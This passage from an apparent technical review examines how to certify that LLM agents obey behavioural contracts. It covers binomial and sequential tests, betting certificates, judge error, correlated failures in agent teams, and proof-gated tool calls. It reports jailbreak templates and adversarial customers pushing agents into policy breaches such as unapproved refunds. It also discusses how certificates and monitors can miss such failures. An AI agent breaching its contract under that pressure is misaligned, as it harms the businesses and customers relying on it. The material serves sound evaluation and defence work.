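D is the drift score, α is a constant upward push, and γD is the pull of recovery, which gets stronger as drift increases. The last term adds random shocks of size σ. The push and pull balance when drift equals α/γ, which is 0.2 if α is 0.02 and γ is 0.1. Drift tends to fall when it is above that level and rise when it is below, so it settles around an average of α/γ.

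The mathematics is standard, but the main conclusion is weak. In the sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues give "the design criterion" as γ > α, which keeps average drift below 1. But the drift score is a weighted average of two quantities between 0 and 1, so average drift cannot exceed 1 for any agent. An agent with an average drift of 0.99 would meet the criterion while breaking nearly all of its rules.

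The preprint also gives a stricter formula for the γ needed to keep drift below a chosen ceiling with a chosen probability. The formula applies to a single moment after drift has settled. The chance that drift exceeds the ceiling at some point during a session is higher and grows with the session's length.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that drift settles. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models diverged from their goals in rewriting tasks and simulated customer service. The divergence levelled off, and reminding the models of their goals at the fourth and seventh turns reduced it.

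Bhardwaj's data fit the model less well than he claims. A process that starts below its average should rise quickly at first and then level off, but drift in his 12-turn sessions did the opposite. He reports that the fitted curves explain 49% to 75% of the variation and takes this as confirmation. The theorem also implies that average drift should rise when recovery is switched off, but in his ablation study it was the same to three decimal places (although that study has its own problems).

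A more basic problem is that he does not connect drift to p. He gives the example of a company that requires p ≥ 0.99, δ = 0.10 and k = 3, and writes that the company can use the stricter formula to find the recovery rate it needs. None of those three parameters appears in the formula, and he offers no way to convert them into an upper limit on drift.

An agent can have a low drift score even when p is zero. Suppose the shop's contract has 12 equally weighted rules, and the agent exceeds the refund limit at every step but obeys the other 11. Every session then breaches the contract, but the share of rules broken is 1/12, or 0.083. With the default weights from the sequel, this adds only 0.05 to the drift score, and nothing else raises the score if the agent's mix of actions is otherwise normal.

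Drift can be roughly linked to p, but guaranteeing a high p this way requires extremely low drift. A 100-step session with 12 rules gives the agent 1,200 opportunities to break a rule. If the agent breaks an average share d of the rules at each step, the expected number of breaches is 1,200d, and the share of sessions with any breach cannot be larger than that. For this bound to guarantee that 95% of sessions are free of violations, d would have to be about 0.00004 or less. Average drift in the 12-turn sessions was between 0.069 and 0.198.

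## How many runs does it take to show that the threshold is met?

Neither the recovery lemma nor the drift score gives a value of p for a real agent, so the shop has to run test sessions and count the ones that comply. The threshold p might require that 99% of the agent's sessions have no hard violation. The test also has a confidence level, which is separate from p. At 95% confidence, an agent that falls short of the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing.

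### What thirty clean sessions support

In Bhardwaj's main experiment, each of three models completed 30 clean sessions. For each model, this supports a threshold of about 0.90 at 95% confidence, but not one much higher, because an agent whose true rate of clean sessions was 90.5% would still complete 30 in a row about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05).

This reasoning is the exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The lower limit L is the rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have a 5% chance. If all n sessions are clean, Lⁿ = 0.05, so the number of clean sessions needed for a threshold p is:

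n = ln 0.05 / ln p

Breaches lower the limit, and the shop then needs a larger sample to make up for them.

| Threshold p | Sessions needed with no breach | With one breach | With two breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

Each extra nine in the required compliance rate multiplies the number of runs needed by ten. To show that breaches occur in fewer than one conversation in a million, the shop would need about three million conversations without a breach, which is three years of its traffic.

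A test that allows no breaches also often fails agents that meet the threshold. An agent with half the permitted failure rate passes only about 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate passes 74% of the time. The shop should therefore use a larger sample and allow a few breaches, or use an agent that fails much less often than the threshold permits.

Finding thousands of realistic tasks and judging the results correctly is probably harder than paying for the sessions. Bhardwaj puts the cost of the 420 sessions in his main experiment at $3.09. Even at a hundred times that rate, 2,995 sessions would cost about $2,200.

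The shop can test both the hard and soft halves of (p, δ, k)-satisfaction on the same 299 sessions without using a stricter confidence level. To pass overall, an agent that falls short on either half would have to pass that half's test by luck.

The formula assumes that sessions are independent draws from the tasks the agent will face. Bhardwaj's 30 sessions covered ten tasks. If a model always behaved the same way on a given task, they would count as only ten independent sessions, and ten clean sessions support a threshold of just 0.74. Streaks of failures would also reduce the effective sample. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for streaks in 19 combinations of agent and test condition and found a reduction of about 13% in the worst case.

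### Two thresholds and an early finish

With a fixed sample, the shop has to run all 299 sessions even if the agent breaks the refund rule in five of the first ten. Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945 can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It needs two thresholds, p₀ and p₁. An agent should fail if its probability of compliance is at or below p₀ and pass if it is at or above p₁, and either verdict is acceptable in between.

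Suppose p₀ is 0.85 and p₁ is 0.95. The shop keeps a running ratio of how likely the results so far are under p₁ to how likely they are under p₀. The ratio starts at 1. A clean session multiplies it by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and a breach multiplies it by 0.05/0.15, or one third. The agent passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it drops to about 1/20. An agent can pass with 27 clean sessions in a row, and each breach means it needs about ten more clean sessions.

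Bhardwaj and colleagues say that this test needs roughly 58 sessions, compared with 184 for a fixed-sample bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. The 58 is an average, so some tests take much longer. Most of the reduction comes from comparing the test with Hoeffding's bound, which holds for any true rate but is loose for rates near 1. An exact binomial test with the same two thresholds, and at most a 5% chance of either mistake, needs 93 sessions and allows eight breaches.

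They report a larger difference for finer accuracy, about 300 sessions against 18,445. The figure of 300 is consistent with testing an agent that never fails against a p₀ of 0.99. In that case the exact binomial bound needs 299 sessions without a failure, so Wald's test saves no sessions.

### Stopping when the dashboard looks good

Teams often watch a dashboard and launch the agent when the numbers look good. Suppose the true compliance rate is exactly 0.90, and the team recalculates the exact binomial bound after every session, planning to stop as soon as the bound reaches 0.90. The team has a 4.7% chance of stopping at session 29 with no breaches. If there has been one breach, it can still stop at session 46, and with more breaches it can stop later. The chance of a false pass is about 10% by session 76 and approaches 100% if the team keeps running sessions indefinitely.

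Wald's test allows a look after every session, so Bhardwaj and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that neither it nor a fixed-sample bound remains valid under this habit. Wald's test does fail if the team stops for a reason other than the ratio crossing one of its preset limits, for example because the ratio has reached 8 and time is short. The method Bhardwaj and colleagues propose instead includes Wald's ratio as a special case.

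The repair, an anytime-valid certificate, works like a series of bets. The shop starts with an imaginary $1 and bets before each session that the agent will comply, at odds that would be fair if the agent's rate were p₀. Its wealth changes by the factor

1 + λ(y − p₀)

where y is 1 for a clean session and 0 for a breach, and λ sets the size of the bet. If p₀ is 0.8 and λ is 0.625, a clean session multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and a breach halves it. If the agent is really no better than p₀, the shop cannot expect to make money. By a theorem that Ville published in 1939, its chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The shop can look as often as it likes and issue the certificate whenever its wealth reaches $20.

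Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their software on 8,000 simulated series of 500 missions, in which the true rate was exactly p₀. For each of the six bet sizes they tried, at most 4.71% of the series wrongly received a certificate, below the 5% limit.

The size of the bet matters more than their account suggests. They report that certificates took an average of 14.6 missions with the largest bet and 403.9 with the smallest, and describe this as a difference in detection time. But these times come from the same simulations, in which every certificate was a mistake. With the largest bet, a single breach wipes out 99% of the wealth. An agent with a true rate of 0.9 would then get a certificate less than a third of the time, however long the test ran. With λ at 0.625, the same agent would take about 80 sessions on average. If the shop doesn't know what rate to expect, it can divide the initial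 dollar among several bet sizes, which keeps the guarantee but makes the test somewhat slower.

The betting method does not require independent sessions, but its certificate rejects only the claim that the agent's chance of complying stayed at or below p₀ throughout the test. That is what the shop wants to know if the agent's rate is constant, but if the agent gets worse, the certificate may describe only the past. In one check, the software issued a certificate at mission 14 and correctly left it in place through 340 consecutive failures. A shop would want a second test running in the opposite direction to detect deterioration.

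None of these methods guards against false passes when a team starts a new test after each failure. If the team tests 20 versions of a prompt separately at 95% confidence, and none is better than the threshold, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far apply only if the shop knows which sessions complied. A program can check whether a refund exceeded $200, but a person or another language model has to judge whether a reply followed a rule about tone. Bhardwaj's judge gave 72 verdicts per session, one for each of 12 rules at each of six turns. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of verdicts, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 52% of compliant sessions (1 − 0.99⁷²). To keep that share below 1%, it could make only about one false alarm in 7,200 verdicts.

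His judge may have been much better than this on the hard rules. If six of the 12 rules were hard, as his tables suggest, the judge gave the three models with perfect scores 3,240 verdicts on hard rules and raised no alarms. Its false-alarm rate on those verdicts was therefore probably below 0.1%. But a judge that never flagged anything would produce the same scores, so they are little evidence of how many violations his judge missed.

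He hoped the judge would agree with a human expert at a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, a common standard for individual verdicts but a very weak one for whole sessions. If one verdict in 12 is truly a violation and the judge makes as many false alarms as misses, a kappa of 0.75 means a false alarm on about 2% of compliant verdicts. At that rate, the judge would flag 78% of 72-verdict sessions that contain no violations.

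If the shop knows how often the judge is wrong, it can correct the result. Let *a* be the share of clean sessions that the judge flags, and s the share of violating sessions that it flags. The true share of sessions with a violation is:

v = (share flagged − a) / (s − a)

For example, if the judge flags 55% of sessions, a is 0.515 and s is 0.95, then v is 8%. But if a is really 0.49, v is 13%, and if a is 0.54, v is 2.4%. To estimate a to within 2.5 percentage points, people would have to check about 1,500 clean sessions. They would also need enough sessions with real violations to estimate s, and a good agent produces few of those. The labeled sessions must resemble the ones in the test, since a judge may make different mistakes on a different model's writing. It would be less work for people to judge 299 sessions themselves.

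A more accurate judge is useful as a filter. People can review every session it flags, which removes the false alarms, and the shop then has to allow only for misses. If the judge is known to catch 90% of violating sessions, the shop needs 332 sessions with no confirmed violation to support a threshold of 0.99, compared with 299 for a perfect judge. But the shop has to estimate that catch rate first. It could test the judge on violating sessions written on purpose, but those might be easier to spot than natural ones.

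Some sessions have no verdict. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave unevaluated actions out of the calculation, which is reasonable when a network error is to blame. In one of their tests, however, a model gave unusable responses, most of them empty, on 1,365 of 2,000 missions. They warn that a model that returns nothing might also have failed the contract, so the remaining 635 missions may make the model look more compliant than it is. A cautious team would count sessions without a verdict as breaches.

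### Calculating the probability instead of sampling

Sampling is inefficient when the model's own probabilities are available. If the shop can write out a forbidden tool call, it can calculate exactly how likely the model is to produce it in a given conversation. This works even for a one-in-a-million reply, which would take about a million samples on average to see once. But the model may have many other ways to break the same rule, so the probability of one reply is only a minimum for the probability of a violation.

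BEAVER, a method by Wadhwa and colleagues, systematically searches a model's possible replies to a prompt. It starts with an empty reply and gets the model's probability for every possible next token. It then repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply and checks each finished reply against the rule. Suppose that, at some point in the search, the replies that obey the rule have a total probability of 0.80, those that break it 0.12, and the unresolved ones 0.08. The compliance probability must then be between 0.80 and 0.88. This range is mathematically guaranteed for that prompt, with no confidence level attached, and it narrows as the search continues.

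The experiments used BEAVER on 300 adversarial prompts for each of three tasks, with five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. A prompt was classed as risky if its compliance probability was certainly below 0.9, safe if it was certainly at least 0.9, and undecided otherwise. The table shows the results for two of the tasks.

| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
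|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. On toxic text, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same computing budget. But the sampling method also had to reach certainty, by adding up the exact probabilities of the replies it drew. A shop satisfied with 95% confidence needs far fewer samples. If the compliance probability were 0.9 or more, the chance that the first two replies to a prompt both break the rule would be at most 1%. BEAVER's main advantages are that it gives certainty and can find improbable violations.

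The method is less suited to showing that a model is safe. Between 40% and 54% of the code prompts remained undecided at a threshold of 0.9, and a threshold of 0.99 would be much harder to decide. To save time, the search drops up to 1% of the probability at each token and treats it as unresolved, so the unresolved probability can become large over 32 tokens.

With the exact binomial bound, the results for single prompts can also support a claim about a whole distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues give a minimum of 42% risky contexts for all tasks, but in their detailed results this figure applies only to leaks of private email addresses. The minimum was 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic text.

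An older approach uses PCTL, the logic with probability thresholds. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) model text generation as a Markov chain in which each state is a piece of text. At each step they keep only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen number or total probability, and send the rest to a single end state. A standard model checker then calculates, for example, the probability of reaching a biased sentence. A result of zero applies only to the continuations they kept, so a biased sentence could still be among those they dropped.

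In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to harmful requests. They keep at most two tokens at each of eight steps, which gives up to 256 continuations, and a language model judges which are harmful. With greedy decoding, four small open models refused all 100 requests. But the average probability of a harmful continuation was 0.211 for Mistral-7B and 0.002 to 0.004 for the other three.

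This is good evidence against testing a model with a single greedy reply, but weaker evidence against sampling. At a harm rate of 0.211, 20 sampled replies would include at least one harmful reply more than 99% of the time. As a check, Kapoor and colleagues also sampled 100 full replies for each of 540 combinations of request and jailbreak template, and used a different judge. The rank correlation between the calculated and sampled rates was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model. The calculation is therefore useful for deciding which prompts to test first, but it doesn't replace measuring the actual rate. The probabilities also depend on the judge, and eight tokens are often too few to show what a reply will say.

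All three methods need access to token probabilities, so customers of closed models generally can't use them. BEAVER's guarantees cover sampling at temperature 1 and replies of 16 to 32 tokens, and the number of possible replies grows quickly with length. For reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the long chain of reasoning and calculated probabilities only for the answer that followed. Even when the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the answer was certifiably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another.

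For the shop, the main limitation is that each calculation starts from one fixed prompt. A session also contains the customer's replies and the results of database queries, and the model's token probabilities do not cover either. The shop could take a recorded conversation up to a critical point and calculate the chance that the agent's next action is an unapproved refund, but to estimate p for whole sessions, it would still have to run them.

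### What the result applies to

Bhardwaj and colleagues define a certificate as a lower confidence bound together with its assumptions and scope. The scope is the mix of tasks, the model versions and, if several agents work together, how they are connected. The certificate applies only within that scope. *AgentAssay* passes an agent when the lower confidence bound reaches the threshold and says that this can "directly certify contract compliance", but such a pass has the same limits.

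The task mix can greatly affect the agent's compliance rate. Suppose the agent breaks the refund rule in 20% of sessions about gift cards and never in others. If gift cards make up 2% of the test sessions, the agent's true compliance rate on the test is 0.996, and it could well earn a certificate for 0.99. In December, when gift cards make up 15% of requests, its rate falls to 0.97 even though the agent hasn't changed. The shop could guard against this by testing each kind of request separately, but it would need 299 clean sessions for each kind.

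Customers who want the agent to fail will deliberately change the mix of requests. Kapoor and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B had an average harm probability of 0.004 when they made each request directly. When they tried each request in 18 known jailbreak templates and took the worst result, the average was 0.907. A certificate based on ordinary requests would not have revealed this weakness.

A new model version voids the certificate, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against tools that carry the old one over without telling the user. They also say their work does not show how quickly a certificate loses its value as conditions change. A shop that relies on a certificate should therefore ask its provider for a fixed model version, and run the 299 sessions again before accepting an upgrade.

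## Do the probabilities multiply when several agents work together?

A certificate for one agent does not cover a team. Suppose the shop divides its refund work among three agents: one reads the customer's message, another finds the order and a third applies the refund policy. The shop could avoid a lot of testing if it could calculate the team's p from each agent's p. Bhardwaj's first preprint gives a rule for doing this by multiplying the probabilities. The rule assumes independence, which he did not test until the sequel, where two copies of the same model mostly failed on the same tasks.

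### The multiplication rule

When agent A hands its work to agent B, the chain's compliance probability p is at least the product of the two agents' probabilities and the probability that the handoff succeeds. The chain's tolerance is the sum of the two agents' tolerances and any deviation the handoff introduces. The chain's recovery window is the longer of the two agents' windows.

In Bhardwaj's example, five agents each comply with probability 0.95, and each of the four handoffs between them succeeds with probability 0.98. The chain then complies with probability at least 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 0.714. Even with perfect handoffs, each agent would need to comply with probability of about 0.99 for the chain to reach 0.95.

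The probabilities multiply only under conditional independence, meaning that once B has received a compliant handoff, its chance of complying must not depend on how A's run went. The two contracts must also be compatible. For example, A's policy must not permit any action that B's policy forbids. Taken literally, this condition rules out a sensible division of powers, such as one agent that may issue refunds and a second that may only check them.

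The rule for k is sound. Under the definition, A has to be back in compliance by the end of its session, so a lapse by A can't continue into B's session.

Adding the agents' tolerances gives a safe bound for the team, but the bound can be very loose. Suppose five agents each have ten soft rules and may break one, so δ is 0.1 for each agent. The tolerances add up to 0.5. But even if all five agents break one rule at the same time, the team breaks only five of its 50 rules, a fraction of 0.1.

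The 0.714 could also be too high for compliance with whole contracts, because p applies to the hard and soft halves of a contract separately. An agent could meet each half in 95% of sessions but both halves in only 90%. Five such agents, with the same handoffs, would give a product of about 0.54.

### Two agents that fail together

In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues reported testing the independence assumption on 18,000 missions. They fixed their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance, but recorded them in their own code repository rather than an outside registry. Each mission was a short retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. One agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code rather than a language model checked whether each agent had obeyed its hard constraints.

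The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B and failed on 38% to 39% of missions. The second agent ran the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from a different vendor. Each pairing ran 6,000 missions.

| Second agent | Its failure rate | Both fail, if independent | Both failed | Both failed, as a share of missions with any failure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
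| Same model | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Same vendor (Ministral 8B) | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different vendor (Gemma 3 12B) | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio divides the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed by its odds of failing when the first has complied. It would be 1 if the failures were independent. With two copies of one model, the second failed on 92% of the missions the first had failed and 1.4% of the others.

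Some of this association comes from the handoff, because a bad output from the first agent spoils the second agent's input. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran smaller tests in which the agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output, and the failures were still strongly associated.

Task difficulty could explain part of that. Suppose two of the shop's agents each break a rule in 20% of gift-card sessions and never in others, and gift-card sessions make up 5% of the total. Each agent fails in 1% of all sessions, so multiplication predicts that both fail in 0.01%. Even if their failures are independent within gift-card sessions, both fail in 0.2% of all sessions, 20 times the predicted rate. Two models with nothing in common would show the same pattern if both failed more often on gift cards.

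The association was weaker when the second agent ran a different model. This happened in all three arrangements tested, whether the replacement came from the same vendor or another one, and difficulty alone does not explain it. One arrangement also included two copies of Mistral Small that stayed the same in every condition. The association between those two did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that swapping the model caused the difference.

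But a weaker association doesn't always mean fewer joint failures. The pair with Ministral failed together slightly more often than two copies of Mistral Small, because Ministral itself failed so often. A shop that replaces its second agent with a less capable model for variety could be worse off.

### Does a different vendor help?

Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that using a different vendor would lower the association further. They report that it did not, but the evidence is less clear. The estimated odds ratio was lower with a different vendor in all three arrangements, and the difference was statistically significant in the one where two agents worked in parallel. Other measures of association gave different results.

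They had planned to use one of those other measures, Kendall's tau, but decided to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the results, which they disclose. Their motive was reasonable, because the odds ratio is less affected when one agent fails much more often than the other, as Ministral did. That agent then has many failures that the other doesn't share, which lowers measures such as the share of overlapping failures.

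The test also had only one replacement model from the same vendor and one from a different vendor, which is too few to say much about vendors in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many more. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points across 349 models on one set of benchmark results and 2 points across 71 models on another. These figures measure whether two wrong models give the same answer, not whether they fail on the same tasks. Matching wrong answers matter to a shop that accepts an answer when two agents agree on it.

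More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong, so better models may not make a team's errors more independent.

### Chains and backups

Joint failures can help or hurt the shop, depending on how it uses the agents. In a chain, both agents have to comply. With two copies of Mistral Small, multiplying their compliance rates gives 38.1%, well below the 59.7% of missions on which both complied.

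A backup or reviewer is meant to make it unlikely that both agents fail. Multiplying their failure rates gives 14.6%, but both failed on 36.3% of missions. If the shop had relied on the 14.6% figure, it would have expected fewer than half the joint failures that occurred.

Both errors are 21.6 percentage points, and they must be equal. If each agent's individual rate stays the same, every extra mission on which both comply means one fewer on which only A fails, one fewer on which only B fails, and one more on which both fail.

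The direction of the error has caused confusion. Bhardwaj warns in the main text of the first preprint that the product is too optimistic for a chain of agents that share a model. In the appendix, he says the product is conservative when the agents' successes are positively correlated, which is correct for two agents. The sequel's advance plan calls the product "anti-conservative", although the same hypothesis predicts that the chain will do better than the product.

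Chains of three or more agents need a stronger condition than positive association between every pair. Suppose three agents each comply on half of missions, and each pair complies together on 26%, slightly more than the 25% expected from independence. All three could still comply together on only 2% of missions, well below the 12.5% obtained by multiplying their individual probabilities. This happens if exactly two comply on 72% of missions and none comply on the remaining 26%.

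The 59.7% result is also consistent with the multiplication rule, which uses the second agent's chance of complying after a compliant handoff. The second agent complied 98.6% of the time when the first did, and 60.6% × 98.6% is 59.7%. The 38.1% figure is lower because it uses the second agent's overall failure rate, which includes failures that the first agent caused. Like the formula for the care-home robot's three layers, this calculation does not require independence. To use it, the shop has to test the second agent on the first agent's compliant outputs, not on a separate set of tasks.

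Suppose the shop uses more reliable agents, a main one and a backup, that each fail in 5% of sessions. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.25% chance that both fail in the same session, or one in 400. In the parallel test, the odds ratio was about 155 for two copies of one model and 18.5 for models from different vendors. If those ratios applied here, two copies would both fail in about one session in 28, and two different models in about one in 52. Either backup would be useful, but much less so than multiplying the rates suggests.

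Majority voting has the same weakness. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider three agents that each comply 61% of the time, where at least two must comply. The vote fails 33.8% of the time if the agents are independent, and about 37% of the time under one pattern of dependence that fits their measurements. A single agent would fail 39% of the time, so voting helps little in either case.

### Limits of the test

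All the agents in the main test were mid-sized open models, and they failed far more often than a shop would accept. In a smaller test, the first agent ran Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, and failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions. The second agent, still Mistral Small, also failed on all 33. If the two had failed independently, they would have failed together on about two missions. But the agents again worked in a chain, so the first agent's mistakes may have caused the second agent's.

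The replacement models differed from Mistral Small in both ability and training, and the test cannot fully separate the two effects. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest comparing models with equal failure rates but different origins, but they have not done this. They also ran the conditions one after another over about four hours on a single day, so a change at the provider could have affected only some of them.

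The tasks came from six generators covering retail and finance. The figures might differ for coding, research and open-ended conversation. No language model combined or judged the agents' outputs, although this is common in practice, and such a judge could miss the same errors as the agents.

The test measured only hard constraints, on replies of at most 160 tokens, so it provides no evidence about how tolerances or recovery windows combine, or about long sessions. The software that produces the certificates comes from a company Bhardwaj is affiliated with, and the same team wrote the contracts and the code that scored them.

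### What the shop can guarantee without independence

If the shop knows only how often each agent complies, it can still use the union bound, which adds up the failure rates, to calculate a guaranteed minimum compliance rate for the chain. For four agents that each comply 75% of the time, that minimum is zero, because each agent could fail on a different quarter of the missions and the chain would then never comply.

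| Compliance of each of four agents | Floor without independence | Product | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.656 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.815 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.961 | 0.99 |

The zero floor is mainly a problem for unreliable agents. When each agent complies 99% of the time, dropping the independence assumption barely lowers the shop's floor. In the example of five agents and four handoffs, the floor would be 0.67 instead of 0.714. When one agent backs up another, though, the range is wide even if both are reliable. Two agents that each fail 1% of the time could both fail on 0% to 1% of missions, while multiplying their failure rates gives 0.01%.

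Measuring how often pairs of agents comply together can raise the lower bound on how often all of them comply. Suppose three agents each comply on 60% of missions, and each pair complies together on 46.5%. The first agent complies without the second on 13.5% of missions and without the third on 13.5%, so it complies without at least one of them on at most 27%. All three therefore comply on at least 33% of missions.

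A common alternative is to fit a statistical model to the same measurements. One standard choice, the one-factor Gaussian copula, attributes the agents' joint failures to a single shared influence and gives 39.2% for these three agents. But the true figure could be as low as 33%, and no amount of data on single agents and pairs could rule that out.

More data can even make the result more misleading. A confidence interval around the model's estimate gets narrower as the sample grows, but it narrows around 39.2%. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated agents with a true rate of 33% and calculated a 95% lower bound from the fitted model. The bound was at or below the true rate in 36% of simulations with 250 missions, and in only 1% with 2,000. When the simulated agents did follow the model, the bound held about 95% of the time. The failing case was one they built on purpose, so it shows what can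 go wrong and not how often real agents behave that way. (An earlier version of the preprint reported a similar failure from a simulation that could not have produced it, which they have corrected.)

Their own method extends the reasoning about pairs to larger teams. Four agents can comply or fail in 16 patterns. The probabilities of these patterns are unknown, but they must add up to one and match what the shop has measured. A linear program, a standard technique for finding the smallest or largest value that linear constraints allow, then finds the lowest possible probability that all four comply. To allow for sampling error, the program uses a confidence interval for each measurement instead of a single value.

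They applied this to four copies of Mistral Small that worked separately on the same 717 missions. The compliance rates of single agents and pairs gave a floor of 24.55% for all four complying, and adding the rates for every group of three raised it to 41.16%. All four actually complied on 53.3% of the missions. Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling error. If the measured rates were exact, the figure would be between 52.7% and 53.4%.

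A direct count does better on this data. All four copies complied on 382 of the 717 missions, so the exact binomial bound from the previous section gives a floor of about 0.50, with no assumption about how their failures are related. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend the direct count whenever the whole team has run together, and the linear program when it hasn't. The program also becomes impractical for large teams, because each extra agent doubles the number of patterns, and 20 agents have more than a million. The number of sessions the shop needs for a direct count does not depend on the size of the team.

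## When is a probability of compliance not enough?

Even a direct count of compliant sessions measures compliance only for the mix of requests in the test. This is a serious weakness when an attacker wants the agent to fail, because they can choose requests the test never included. It also matters when a single failure does permanent damage.

### Customers who choose their inputs

The threshold p applies to an average over a distribution of inputs, so an agent with a compliance rate of 0.999 can fail every time on a set of inputs that makes up no more than one session in a thousand. Suppose one ordinary customer in 10,000 phrases a complaint in a particular odd way, and the shop's agent always overpays when this happens. Its compliance rate is 0.9999, and it has a 74% chance of completing the 2,995 clean sessions that support a threshold of 0.999. A dishonest customer who discovers the phrasing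 gets an unapproved refund on every attempt.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, measured this gap for agents in a simulated online shop. With the shop's policy in its prompt as the only safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy on 93% of 115 ordinary tasks, but on only four (24%) of 17 tasks in which the customer wanted something the policy forbids. GPT-5's compliance dropped less, from 92% to 71%. Seventeen tasks are too few for a precise rate, but Claude's drop is much too large to be chance.

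Claude's reported overall rate of 77.4% matches its rate across all 199 tasks in the shop and airline tests, 34 of which were adversarial. The rate would be 86% without the adversarial tasks and about 61% if they made up half of the total.

Attackers can also try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability f, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

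| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the total risk below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the shop would need a failure rate of about one in 19,500 on the attacker's chosen inputs. The true risk may rise faster than in the table, since an attacker can learn from each failed attempt. Bhardwaj's stress tests don't cover this, because they used three fixed kinds of hostile message rather than an attacker who adapts.

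A probabilistic definition could assign no probabilities to customers' messages, as Delahaye and Caillaud's contracts allow. Then p would be the compliance rate on the worst possible message. This is the right quantity for a shop with hostile customers, but a sample of sessions cannot establish it, because the sample may not include the worst message.

### Acts that cannot be undone

Using the recovery window k assumes that a return to compliance makes up for the violation. A polite reply after a rude one may do that. But if the agent sends one customer's address to another, nothing it does in the next three steps can take it back. The shop may be able to reclaim a mistaken payment, but only if the recipient or the bank cooperates. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that compensation cannot undo every harm.

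Bhardwaj's definition partly allows for this, since the contract's author can make such a rule a hard constraint. The rule is then protected only by the threshold p, and a threshold of 0.99 still permits a permanent breach in one session out of a hundred.

The alternative is to enforce the rule outside the model, with a gate between the agent and its tools. A gate is ordinary software that checks each proposed action and runs only those that obey the rules. Sampling then affects what the agent proposes but cannot cause a forbidden action. The system as a whole can therefore achieve all-runs satisfaction, which the model alone cannot. A gate can enforce safety properties such as the refund limit, but it cannot make the agent do anything useful.

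### A proof before every tool call

Ciliberto and colleagues propose a gate that requires a mathematical proof. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps spending at €2,000, allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate, and permits only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox that holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The agent can act on the world only through the contract's tools.

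Each tool comes with a model, which lists every state that could occur during a call, including errors, time-outs and changes made by other people. A call then goes through five steps:

1. The Airlock shows the agent a view of the current state, which may hide private details.
2. The agent chooses a tool call and supplies a proof in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check.
3. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof must establish, so the agent cannot substitute an easier statement.
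4. The Airlock checks that the contract allows the call, that no other call has run since the agent's view, and that the proof is valid.
5. If all the checks succeed, the Airlock runs the call. If not, nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

Let D(s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's model, a call that starts in state s could put the system in state s′ at some point. The agent must prove that, for every compliant state s that fits its view:

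at least one s′ satisfies D(s, s′), and every s′ that satisfies D(s, s′) is compliant

The first part rules out calls that the model doesn't cover. Without it, a call with no listed outcomes would pass automatically.

Suppose the shop's contract limits unapproved refunds to a total of $200 per order, and the agent has already refunded $180. If it requests another $180, the total could reach $360, so no valid proof exists. The agent therefore can't get around the limit by paying $900 in instalments. A request for $20 leads to a total of either $180 or $200, and both comply. If the agent couldn't see the earlier refund, it would have to allow for any total up to $200, so it couldn't justify even a $1 refund until it had looked up the order.

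The state can change while the agent works on a proof, so the proof must also cover whatever could happen during a set number of the control steps that the Airlock runs between calls. The proof expires after that many steps. If the deadline is close, the control steps also end the contract and refund the escrowed fee.

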